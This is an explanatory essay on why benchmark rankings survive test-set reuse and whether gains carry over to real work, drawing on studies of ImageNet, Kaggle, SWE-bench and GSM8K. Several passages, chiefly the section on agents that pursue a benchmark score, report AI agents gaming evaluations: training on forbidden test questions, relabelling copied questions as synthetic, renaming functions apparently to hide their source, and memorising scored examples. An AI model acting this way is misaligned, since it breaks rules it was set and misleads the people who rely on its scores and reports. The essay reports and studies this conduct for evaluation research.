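Suppose the teams' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 11 tasks, the standard error is 15 points and the expected correlation is only 0.31. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.5 points and the expected correlation is above 0.99. Small tests also leave more room for overfitting. In Fregonara and colleagues' results, tuning on the test set added 0.1 points on the largest benchmark and 1.8 on the smallest.

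The execution track had only 13 teams, so its observed correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Its public ranking could have been moderately informative or not informative at all.

The same formula helps explain why the ImageNet ranking changed so little on new images. The models that Recht and colleagues tested had original accuracies from 21% to 83%, so a point or two of noise or overfitting could hardly disturb the overall order. But among the leading models, the original first and fourth were only 0.4 points apart, and on the new images they finished third and first with the same rounded accuracy. A new record usually beats the old one by a similarly small margin, so a stable ranking across a decade of models doesn't show that any particular record was a real improvement.

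## Why has reuse done less damage than theory allows?

Researchers have tested far more models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 than the few hundred an attacker would need, yet the rebuilt test sets and the Kaggle contests showed little sign of adaptive overfitting. Researchers have proposed four explanations for the difference, which could all be true at once.

### Models make similar mistakes

The union bound treats every new model as a separate risk, which is too pessimistic when models fail on the same examples. If an unusually easy sample of test images inflates one model's score, it inflates a similar model's score by nearly the same amount, so testing both is hardly riskier than testing one.

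Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. They defined similarity as the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong. If models with error rates a and b made their mistakes independently, their similarity would be

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This formula gives an average of 0.62 over the 2,145 pairs of models, but the actual average was 0.85. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

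By one calculation, the standard union bound allows researchers to test about 257,000 models on 50,000 images and still be 95% confident that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking the similarity between models into account allows about four times as many. The number rises to about 100 million if we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that models err independently on the rest.

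These figures apply to models chosen before anyone sees a score. When scores guide the choice, the number of possible models exceeds even 100 million after two rounds of feedback. Mania and colleagues proved that similarity can also help in this case if a fairly small set of representative models resembles all the models someone might build. They didn't measure whether real research meets this condition, but they did examine an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, in which earlier results guided later choices. Its 20 highest-rated designs had an average similarity of 97.6%. However, models with the same average accuracy as these designs, 96.9%, would have a similarity of 94% even if their mistakes were independent.

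### Many possible answers

In a yes/no test, an attacker can turn a bad guesser into a good one by reversing its answers. This doesn't work with 1,000 classes, because learning that an answer is wrong rules out only one of them. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved a limit on how far k submissions can raise a blind guesser's score above chance. With m classes and n test examples, the limit is of the order of the larger of

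√(k·log n/(mn)) and k·log n/n

While the first term is larger, reaching the same limit with ten classes takes five times as many submissions as with two.

With many classes, though, the second term, which doesn't depend on the number of classes, soon dominates. Ignoring logarithms, this happens after n/m submissions, which is only 50 on ImageNet. The only attack known to come close to the limit set by this term needs the test images and an impractical amount of computing. ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore protect it mainly because good attacks are hard to carry out.

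Researchers also start from working models rather than random guesses. Feldman and colleagues gave an attacker the outputs of an ordinary ImageNet model that was about 75% accurate. The most effective strategy was to consider only the classes the model ranked most likely for each image, which can reduce the choice to two. Their best attack overfitted by about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. By comparison, a majority vote of 5,000 random guessers would gain about 10 points on 50,000 yes/no questions. Extra classes matter less as models improve, because a good model already rules out most of them.

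### Responding only to clear records

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers in effect follow the Ladder's rule by building only on results that clearly beat the previous best. If they do, the test set has much less influence on what they try next.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculated how much this helps. Suppose a researcher submits up to 50 models to a test set of 5,000 examples, learns only whether each one beats the best so far, and stops after seven records. The first model always sets a record, so the other six records can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. The union bound then limits the error to 4.7 points with 95% confidence, compared with about 20 points if the researcher saw every exact score.

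Researchers usually see exact scores, and often the individual mistakes as well, which weakens this explanation. They may ignore the extra detail, but that is a guess. Allouah and Duchi's result implies that the explanation is also weaker for leaderboards with many criteria.

Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt proposed a related idea in 2019, that researchers have short memories and new models draw little on results more than a year or two old. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object that the idea seems impossible to test and offers no way to detect overfitting when it does happen.

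### Successful methods have short descriptions

Arora and Zhang's explanation depends on how briefly the winning model can be described. If k bits (yes/no choices) are enough, the model is one of at most 2ᵏ possibilities. The union bound then limits the gap between its error on n test examples and its true error to the order of √(k/n), no matter how many other models people tested.

A list of a network's parameters would be far too long for this to help, so Arora and Zhang measure the length of the recipe for training it instead. Other researchers who follow a published recipe start from different random parameters and get a different network, but its accuracy should be about the same.

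The length of a recipe depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep since the test set was created but knows everything about the field up to that point. This referee understands "Train with momentum 0.9" because that technique is older than ImageNet. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on ImageNet, so the recipe has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

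If e is the error rate on n test examples, the true error rate is at most the value of p that solves

p = e + √(2·ln 2·p(1 − p)·(k + log₂(C/δ))/n)

where C is the longest description allowed and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Arora and Zhang set C at 5,000 bits and δ at 5%. Their main example is ResNet-152, a 2015 network that missed the right class with all five of its guesses on 4.49% of 50,000 ImageNet images. They described it in 426 bits. The solution is p = 7.39%, so the true error rate is at most 2.9 points above the measured one. By contrast, the general bound for models chosen in the light of exact scores rules out nothing at all after 10,000 models.

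The figure of 426 bits assumes that the referee already knows the recipe for AlexNet, whose inventors had developed it on data from an earlier contest. Without that assumption, and with a less compact way of counting English words, the description takes 1,032 bits and the bound rises to 9.49%. Both bounds are too loose to confirm a ranking, since DenseNet-264, the other network in the paper, had an error rate only 0.8 points higher than ResNet-152's.

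A short description also doesn't prove that overfitting is small. The majority-vote attack with 500 guessers takes only 500 bits to describe, not many more than the recipe for ResNet-152, with all of them chosen to suit the test set. The designers of a network presumably make most of their choices for other reasons, but we can't tell that from the length of the recipe.

### A test with AI research agents

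No human expert can forget everything learned since 2012, but an AI agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones. Bertran and colleagues used this to test whether successful methods really have short descriptions. Their agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, worked on eight datasets that covered images, text, census records and artificial gene data. The experiment had three steps:

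1. An "explorer" repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and asked for its score on validation data. Each new best score counted as a checkpoint.
2. A "compressor" read the explorer's notes and code and described the method in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. A "reproducer" received this description and the training data, but not the validation data, the notes or the code. It then trained its own model.

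With 32-token descriptions, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. One description for judging film reviews named just a small language model and a few training settings. Reproducers with a blank description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short descriptions passed on what the explorer had learned. In a language-modelling run with about 30 unusual choices, 16 tokens were enough to keep the performance, but 8 were not.

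In the other half of the study, the researchers told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which is one bit of information per attempt. On all eight datasets, this explorer did at least as well on held-out data as explorers that saw exact scores. Exact scores evidently helped the agents little, which supports the idea that clear records matter most. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. Two of those tasks had only two classes, so a large number of classes can't explain the result there.

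The evidence for short descriptions is less precise than the 38 out of 41 result makes it appear. The 5% margin is relative, so if an explorer reached 94% on CIFAR-10, a reproducer could score 4.7 points lower and still pass. The formal guarantee is also weak, and it covers only the reproducer's model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, even a 32-token description allows an error of about 20 points.

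The reproducers also differed from Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee because Claude had been trained on years of published work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some descriptions may have been short because that training already covered what works on those test sets. This can't explain the result on the artificial gene data, where the reproducers passed at all four checkpoints.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the method fail. They told explorers to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. For some tasks, they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set, which on CIFAR-10 went from 5,000 images to 200. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents with 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the validation result in all 38 of these cases and in 6 of the other 64.

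A short description can therefore expose blatant cheating. In these runs the agents had generally trained on the validation examples, which is much cruder than choosing models by their validation scores. The experiment doesn't show whether the same check would detect honest tuning that inflates a score by a point or two.

### Larger searches

Agents may eventually test far more models than any human team could. If they only picked the best from a longer list, Arora and Zhang's bound would hardly change, because naming one recipe out of a million takes 20 bits. Adding these bits to the description of ResNet-152 raises the bound from 7.39% to about 7.47%. A search that kept thousands of small changes, each because it raised the score slightly, would raise the bound much more, because the description would have to include them all.

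The other explanations depend on the agents and the setup. Agents that run on the same language model may well propose similar methods, although none of these studies measured that. Extra classes will matter less as models improve. Developers can hide the exact scores so that agents respond only to clear records, but this would be hard to impose on a whole field of human researchers.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* reports experiments in which a small language model improved a program that classifies types of forest. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposed changes per round, all tested on the same examples. One common rule keeps the best-scoring change in each round if it beats the current program. With 2,000 test examples, about 19% of the changes this rule accepted brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. Even so, the final score overstated the improvement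 by only 0.43 points, compared with a real gain of 7.04. With 10,000 test examples, the overstatement was 0.15 points.

The paper's method, REUSE, requires stronger evidence before accepting a change. It accepted no false improvements in 30 runs at either size. With 2,000 examples it gained 7.02 points, almost as much as the common rule, with about a quarter as many changes. Most of the small records in the other runs had therefore contributed very little.

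*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 contests, found that agents' results eventually got worse in longer searches because of how their models were scored. Earlier studies of agents working on Kaggle contests had attributed this decline to overfitting. When agents scored their own models on validation data they had split off themselves, their final entries beat 57% of human entries on average after 24 hours and 56% after 72. When a separate program scored the models on one fixed, hidden set of examples, the figures were 72% and 76%.

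Hambardzumyan and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing the final entry, using either the examples that had guided the search or examples held out from it. Both methods gave almost the same results, so overfitting to the search examples can't have been a serious problem. They attribute the earlier decline to lucky splits of the data and to bugs, one of which gave models perfect scores. They add that real overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

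None of these searches was especially large. The forest experiments tested at most 1,600 changes per run, far fewer than the submissions to the most popular Kaggle contest. The results show that automated search isn't unusually prone to overfitting at this scale, but they don't show what would happen after millions of attempts.

### Agents that pursue a benchmark score

All four explanations assume that researchers learn about the test examples only through scores, but an agent with internet access may be able to download the examples. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model to score highly on a chosen benchmark. The agents could use any method and any data except the benchmark's test data. The study used four models and seven benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and health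 advice.

The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average from 7.5% before training to 23.2%. The versions released by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. Agents did better on narrow targets. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, one agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its version for many uses, while the agent worked only on this test.

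The gap has since narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reached an average of 36.5% with one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version. It beat the official version on BFCL, 93.5% to 84%.

Some agents broke the rule against using test data. In a later batch of runs, Rank and colleagues used a language model to inspect the agents' code and found 23 apparent violations by five agents. One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times to make its model memorise them. Others copied test questions into data they labelled as synthetic. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the violations in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in the copied problems, apparently to hide where they came from. The benchmark gives any run with a detected violation the untrained model's score, so violations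 should have raised the averages only if the inspection missed them.

Capability alone doesn't explain how often agents take such shortcuts. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding them, since the agent with the highest score also broke the rule most often. But the agent in second place, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 21.6% and never broke it.

Short descriptions don't prevent this kind of cheating. "Download the test questions and train on them" is fewer than ten words long, and a fresh agent with internet access could follow it and reproduce the inflated score. Arora and Zhang's argument works only if the referee can't access the test set. Bertran and colleagues met this condition by keeping the validation data from the reproducers, but they acknowledge that a language model may already have memorised some of it during training.

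Agents can also differ in how they treat the same target. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes 12 runs in which agents wrote programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation, without human supervision. One agent consistently chose general methods, even when this lowered its score. Another pursued the score by any available means, including memorising the examples used to calculate it. Anyone comparing the two by score alone would tend to pick the second. The paper therefore recommends that such systems always include a held-out test and prevent agents from carrying information about the scored examples from one attempt to the next.

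## Do gains carry over to different data and to practical use?

Researchers have tested gains on fresh examples from the same source. They have also looked for gains on other datasets of the same kind, on data from different sources, and in real work. There is less evidence for each of these three settings than for the one before it, although most users care about real work.

### From a score to a decision

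Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests. An employer who picks staff by how well they complete sequences of numbers assumes that this skill reflects their general mental ability. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it names. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adapts the theory of test validity to machine learning, and splits the argument from a benchmark score to a practical decision into steps:

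- Generalisation: the result holds for new examples from the same source.
- Extrapolation: the result holds on other benchmarks for the same task.
- Conceptualisation: the result holds for the task itself, such as classifying images. The labels, the images and the scoring rule all have to represent that task well.
- Decision: somebody should act on the result. The score has to reflect what users gain or lose, and using the model must be fair to different groups and do no wider harm.

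One weak step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound, and on ImageNet the scoring rule is a weak step. Each photograph has a single correct label, although by one estimate about 20% of them could reasonably have several. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per photograph. Given a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a program gets full marks for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but none for guessing two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects in the street. When researchers rescored the models using several expert labels per image, the differences between models shrank.

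*The Benchmarking Epistemology* concludes that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but not about how often they will be right. The main evidence comes from experiments that repeated the comparison on other data.

### Other datasets from the web

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets other than ImageNet, with subjects such as food, birds, cars and textures. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The table gives the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets.

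| How they used each network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Left the ImageNet-trained network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output | 0.99 |
| Trained the whole network further on the new dataset (fine-tuning) | 0.96 |
| Trained the same design from scratch on the new dataset | 0.55 |

They converted each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before calculating the correlations. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, from 49 to 99, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes them.

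The networks in the last row were not trained on ImageNet, so that row is the best test of the designs themselves. The correlation there was 0.86 for the five datasets with more than 10,000 examples, but only 0.29, and not statistically significant, for the seven smaller ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites this study as showing that rankings carried over almost perfectly, but that is true only of networks first trained on ImageNet.

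Kornblith and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.99 after retraining every network on ImageNet with the same settings. When they instead used the versions that developers had released, the correlation for unchanged networks was low and not significant. They traced this to four training settings, including label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right answer. The settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on the other datasets was about as large as the difference between the worst network and the best.

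Some of these settings slightly improved scores on ImageNet, the most popular benchmark in the field, but made the networks much less useful for other tasks. In Braganza's terms, those settings lay at more than 90° to the goal. The harm was minor when users fine-tuned the whole network, so it mattered mostly to people who wanted to use a network as it was.

### A deliberately different dataset

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether researchers would have arrived at the same network designs if they had competed on a very different dataset. They built one the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but left out ImageNet's classes. The images came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned pictures from the web. They used a language model to select the images whose captions best matched the dictionary definition of each class, and did not have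 people check the labels. The result is noisier than ImageNet, and its images are different enough that a network trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97% of the time.

They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch, from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the datasets, with a slope of 1.01.

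Salaudeen and Hardt already knew the ImageNet ranking, so they could have kept tuning until they reproduced it. To prevent this, they gave every design the same number of tuning runs and widened the search only if a network failed to train. The match is also very unlikely to be luck, since nine designs can be ordered in 362,880 ways.

The choice of designs is a more serious limitation. Salaudeen and Hardt picked influential ones, judging influence partly by whether the main software libraries offered them. A design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have spread so widely. The result therefore applies to influential designs, and the design in a typical record-breaking paper might do worse on other data.

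Scores carried over far less well than rankings. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt collected a new version of ImageNet by searching LAION's captions, and networks trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version. They attribute this to ImageNet's makers having people look at each picture before accepting it, which favoured simple, stereotypical examples. Searching by caption alone has less of this bias.

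### Trained models on changed data

Users often apply a trained model to data that differs from its training data, which is called distribution shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on data like their training data with their accuracy on changed data. In most cases the models lay close to a straight line when the two accuracies were plotted on scales stretched near 0% and 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the changed data that the line accounts for.

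| First test | Second test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, with photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.98 |
| Wildlife cameras | Wildlife cameras in new places | 66 pretrained on ImageNet | 0.88 |
| Wildlife cameras | Wildlife cameras in new places | 63 trained from scratch | 0.54 |

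Old methods, such as nearest neighbours, usually fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, settings or training time moved it along the line but not off it.

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples that models must classify by whether they contain breast cancer. Miller and colleagues tested models on samples from a hospital that supplied no training data and stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The differences remained after averaging ten training runs of each model. The new hospital could not have used the original scores to choose among these models.

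*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when training data contain errors and many irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on the original kind of data can even be less accurate on changed data.

### Data collected for practical purposes

Like ImageNet, all 12 datasets in the 2018 transfer study came from the web, often through keyword searches. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt chose six datasets that specialists had collected for particular applications, including four from Kaggle contests. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and searched widely for the best settings for each.

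When the comparison included the weakest networks, such as AlexNet, higher ImageNet accuracy clearly went with better results. Most of that relationship disappeared among networks above 70% on ImageNet. The table covers only these stronger networks and puts every task's score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for every 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
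| Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 points |
| Identify animals photographed by wildlife cameras | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Detect melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.44 | 0.5 points |
| Diagnose diseases of cassava plants | 0.12 | 0.2 points |
| Grade eye damage caused by diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 points |
| Classify land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 points |

On the satellite images there was almost nothing left to gain, since every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5%. The eye images left more room for improvement, but a better ImageNet network didn't provide it. The contest scored entries by their agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect, and the winner reached 0.936. Fang and colleagues raised their networks' scores by at least 0.03 with extra training data, larger images and more random distortion of the training images. With these changes,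 the network ResNet-50 scored 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

The choice of score also affects the conclusion. The melanoma contest measured how well a program ranks malignant spots above harmless ones. When Fang and colleagues used plain accuracy instead, they found a closer relationship between performance on the melanoma data and on ImageNet. But only 8.8% of the spots in the melanoma dataset were malignant, so a program that called every spot harmless would be about 91% accurate but useless to a doctor.

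### Why the image studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compared different ranges of models. Suppose every extra point on ImageNet brings one extra point on another dataset, plus or minus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the networks' ImageNet accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation between the two datasets is 0.97, but it falls to 0.45 if that standard deviation is 1 point. This helps explain why accuracies fell so close to a line in the study by Miller and colleagues, which included everything from nearest neighbours to modern networks, and why the correlations in the practical study fell when Fang and colleagues left out the weaker networks.

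But a narrow range shouldn't flatten the slope, and most of the slopes on the practical datasets were close to zero. The networks in the 2018 study also covered a range of only nine points, yet their correlations after ImageNet training were nearly perfect. Different procedures can't explain the contrast either, because Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 with their own set-up. They also ruled out the number of classes and the amount of training data as explanations.

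They think the source of the images is what matters. A network trained on enough pictures from the web may do well on any other web pictures, but not necessarily on scans from an eye clinic. By a standard statistical measure, the practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets. However, this can't be the whole explanation, because better ImageNet networks improved results most on microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, and hardly at all on ordinary photographs of leaves.

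ImageNot doesn't settle whether gains carry over to practical use, because its images also came from the web. It has about a million images, while the practical datasets had between 2,930 and 46,372 for training. In the 2018 study, better designs trained from scratch had a clear advantage only on the larger datasets. A small dataset may not contain enough examples to show which design is better.

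Miller and colleagues also found a very strong correlation on satellite images from a practical task, but there both scores came from satellite images, rather than the first coming from ImageNet. A benchmark built from a practical task can predict later results on that task even if ImageNet can't. Scores on some practical datasets may also help to predict results on others. On five of their six tasks, Fang and colleagues found that a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped to predict its result, even after they allowed for its ImageNet accuracy. They suggest using the average over all six as a benchmark.

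### Can users rely on rankings?

The experiment by Salaudeen and Hardt supports Hardt's view that benchmarks mainly provide rankings, at least for influential designs with plenty of web images. In the study of changed data, rankings also mostly held, although the scores changed. On practical datasets, however, the ranking of the better networks mostly did not carry over.

A ranking is least useful when it carries over badly to new data and the models also differ a lot there. The winner of the cassava contest reported accuracies of 89.5% for one network, 89.4% for a small network meant for phones, and 88.8% for a vision transformer, so a farmer would lose almost nothing by picking the wrong one. At the new hospital in the Camelyon17 study, choosing the wrong model could lower accuracy by 45 points.

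A single ranking of models may also not hold for every dataset. *LOVM* (2023) found that the order of models that connect images with text changes from one dataset to another. Ranking them by ImageNet accuracy misses these changes because it gives the same order for every dataset.

Some users, like the bank that wants to read cheques, need the score as well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* uses the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge as a case study. The challenge invited researchers to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using 15 years of interviews with more than 4,200 families. The 160 entries were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent losing their job. An agency deciding which families to help would mainly need to know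 that even the best predictions were poor.

Salaudeen and Hardt warn that their result doesn't extend to using scores to measure what a model can do. Companies often use language model scores this way.

### Rankings of language models

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on the index, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record in mathematics but was three points behind on software engineering.

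A separate comparison, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It ranked first overall on 206 tasks from 11 areas of work, including law, chip design and biology, but did poorly at software engineering. A company that wants help with programming should therefore look at programming results rather than the overall ranking.

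These comparisons cover a few leading models of similar strength, so they don't show how well rankings carry over among models of very different strength. If language models behave like image networks, rankings should carry over more reliably across that wider range. ImageNot tested this for image networks by training every design from scratch on the same new data, but nobody outside the companies that build language models can do the same for them.

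### Code that passes the tests

Software is one of the few areas where researchers have compared benchmark scores directly with the judgement of people who do the work. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, counts a task as solved if the new code passes automated tests. In practice, a project's maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it, which means adding it to the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment on whether they would accept the code that passes:

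1. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, took solutions to 95 of the tasks from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.
2. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed the solutions that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had really merged. METR did not tell them who had written what.
3. METR counted solutions that had failed the tests as rejected.
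4. It divided each model's acceptance rate by the acceptance rate for human solutions, which was 68%. A model with a rate of 34% would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Their adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 points lower than the test score. Sometimes they objected only to the style of the code, but in other cases the code failed to fix the problem or broke something else.

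The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate. With 47 solutions, that rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true figure could be from about 54% to 82%. The gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers ignored the rule that new code should come with its own tests, which favoured the models. They may also have recognised some of the human solutions.

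Automated tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may fail a different but equally good solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid code.

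It is harder to tell whether gains carried over than whether scores were too high. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference has a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Five models are too few to show whether the gap is growing.

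They are also too few to test the ranking properly, but one comparison suggests that it can miss differences in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. According to the tests, GPT-5 solved 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 solved 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than that of Anthropic's models.

### Work at a research organisation

Epoch has tried to measure how useful AI models are by giving them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to find the context they need and use the same kinds of tools as an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Most benchmarks avoid such tasks because they are hard to grade. In October 2026, the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the tasks' requirements on average.

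These were also the top two models on Epoch's index, so the ranking carried over at the top, as Salaudeen and Hardt would predict. But the index alone couldn't show how far the models were from doing the job. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that then led the index, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

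Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean saving 65% of the work. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write, and checking a model's draft takes two. A draft that needs three more hours of repairs saves five hours, while one that has to be rewritten from scratch wastes two, and both could get the same score. Epoch's results also come from one organisation whose staff mostly do research, and may not apply to a law firm or a factory.

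Measuring programmers' time directly avoids this problem. In early 2025 METR reported that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores have risen a great deal since, so that result probably doesn't describe current models. It also can't show how much time a ten-point gain saves, because that would require similar measurements with models at several scores.

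## What happens when developers can train for the benchmark?

In the ImageNet contest, researchers trained their networks on the same photographs, so a higher score usually pointed to a better method. Most language model benchmarks supply only test questions and a scoring rule. Developers choose their own training data, rarely publish it, and can prepare a model for a particular test. A model may therefore lead because its developer had a better method, more computing power or more interest in that test. Preparing a model for a test can raise its score more than luck or privately testing variants can, because it changes what the model can do.

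### Contamination and training on the test task

Contamination often happens by accident, since developers train on much of the public internet. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming tasks from public software projects, which also publish the human programmers' solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the task description and the human solution word for word.

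Developers can also prepare a model for the kind of question in a benchmark without using the test examples. The makers of StableLM 2, for example, rewrote some of its training text to look more like questions and answers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this "training on the test task" and considered it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Teachers do much the same when they drill pupils on similar items from other tests, a practice people already disagreed about in Campbell's time.

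Some methods come close to training on the benchmark itself. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing training text by its similarity to benchmark examples. The researchers scored a sample of 10 million documents, trained a program to predict scores for the rest, and kept the highest-scoring documents. Even these were only moderately similar to any benchmark example, so the method mostly finds related text rather than copies of the questions.

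Developers can remove a benchmark's questions from their training data and still train for the kind of work it tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its tasks for training agents that type commands into a computer with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can find copied questions, but it isn't meant to stop the training tasks from teaching the skills that the benchmarks test.

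### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this with a new set called GSM1k, which they built without using any language models:

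1. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps.
2. Other people reviewed the problems and solved them without seeing the intended answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check.
3. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

The new problems seem to have been no harder than the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K.

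Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both sets. For a model that gets 80% right, the difference between its scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so luck could explain a drop of one or two points but not eight.

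Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more points on the new problems, with a correlation of 0.6. This suggests that some had partly memorised the benchmark. But even the models with inflated scores had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

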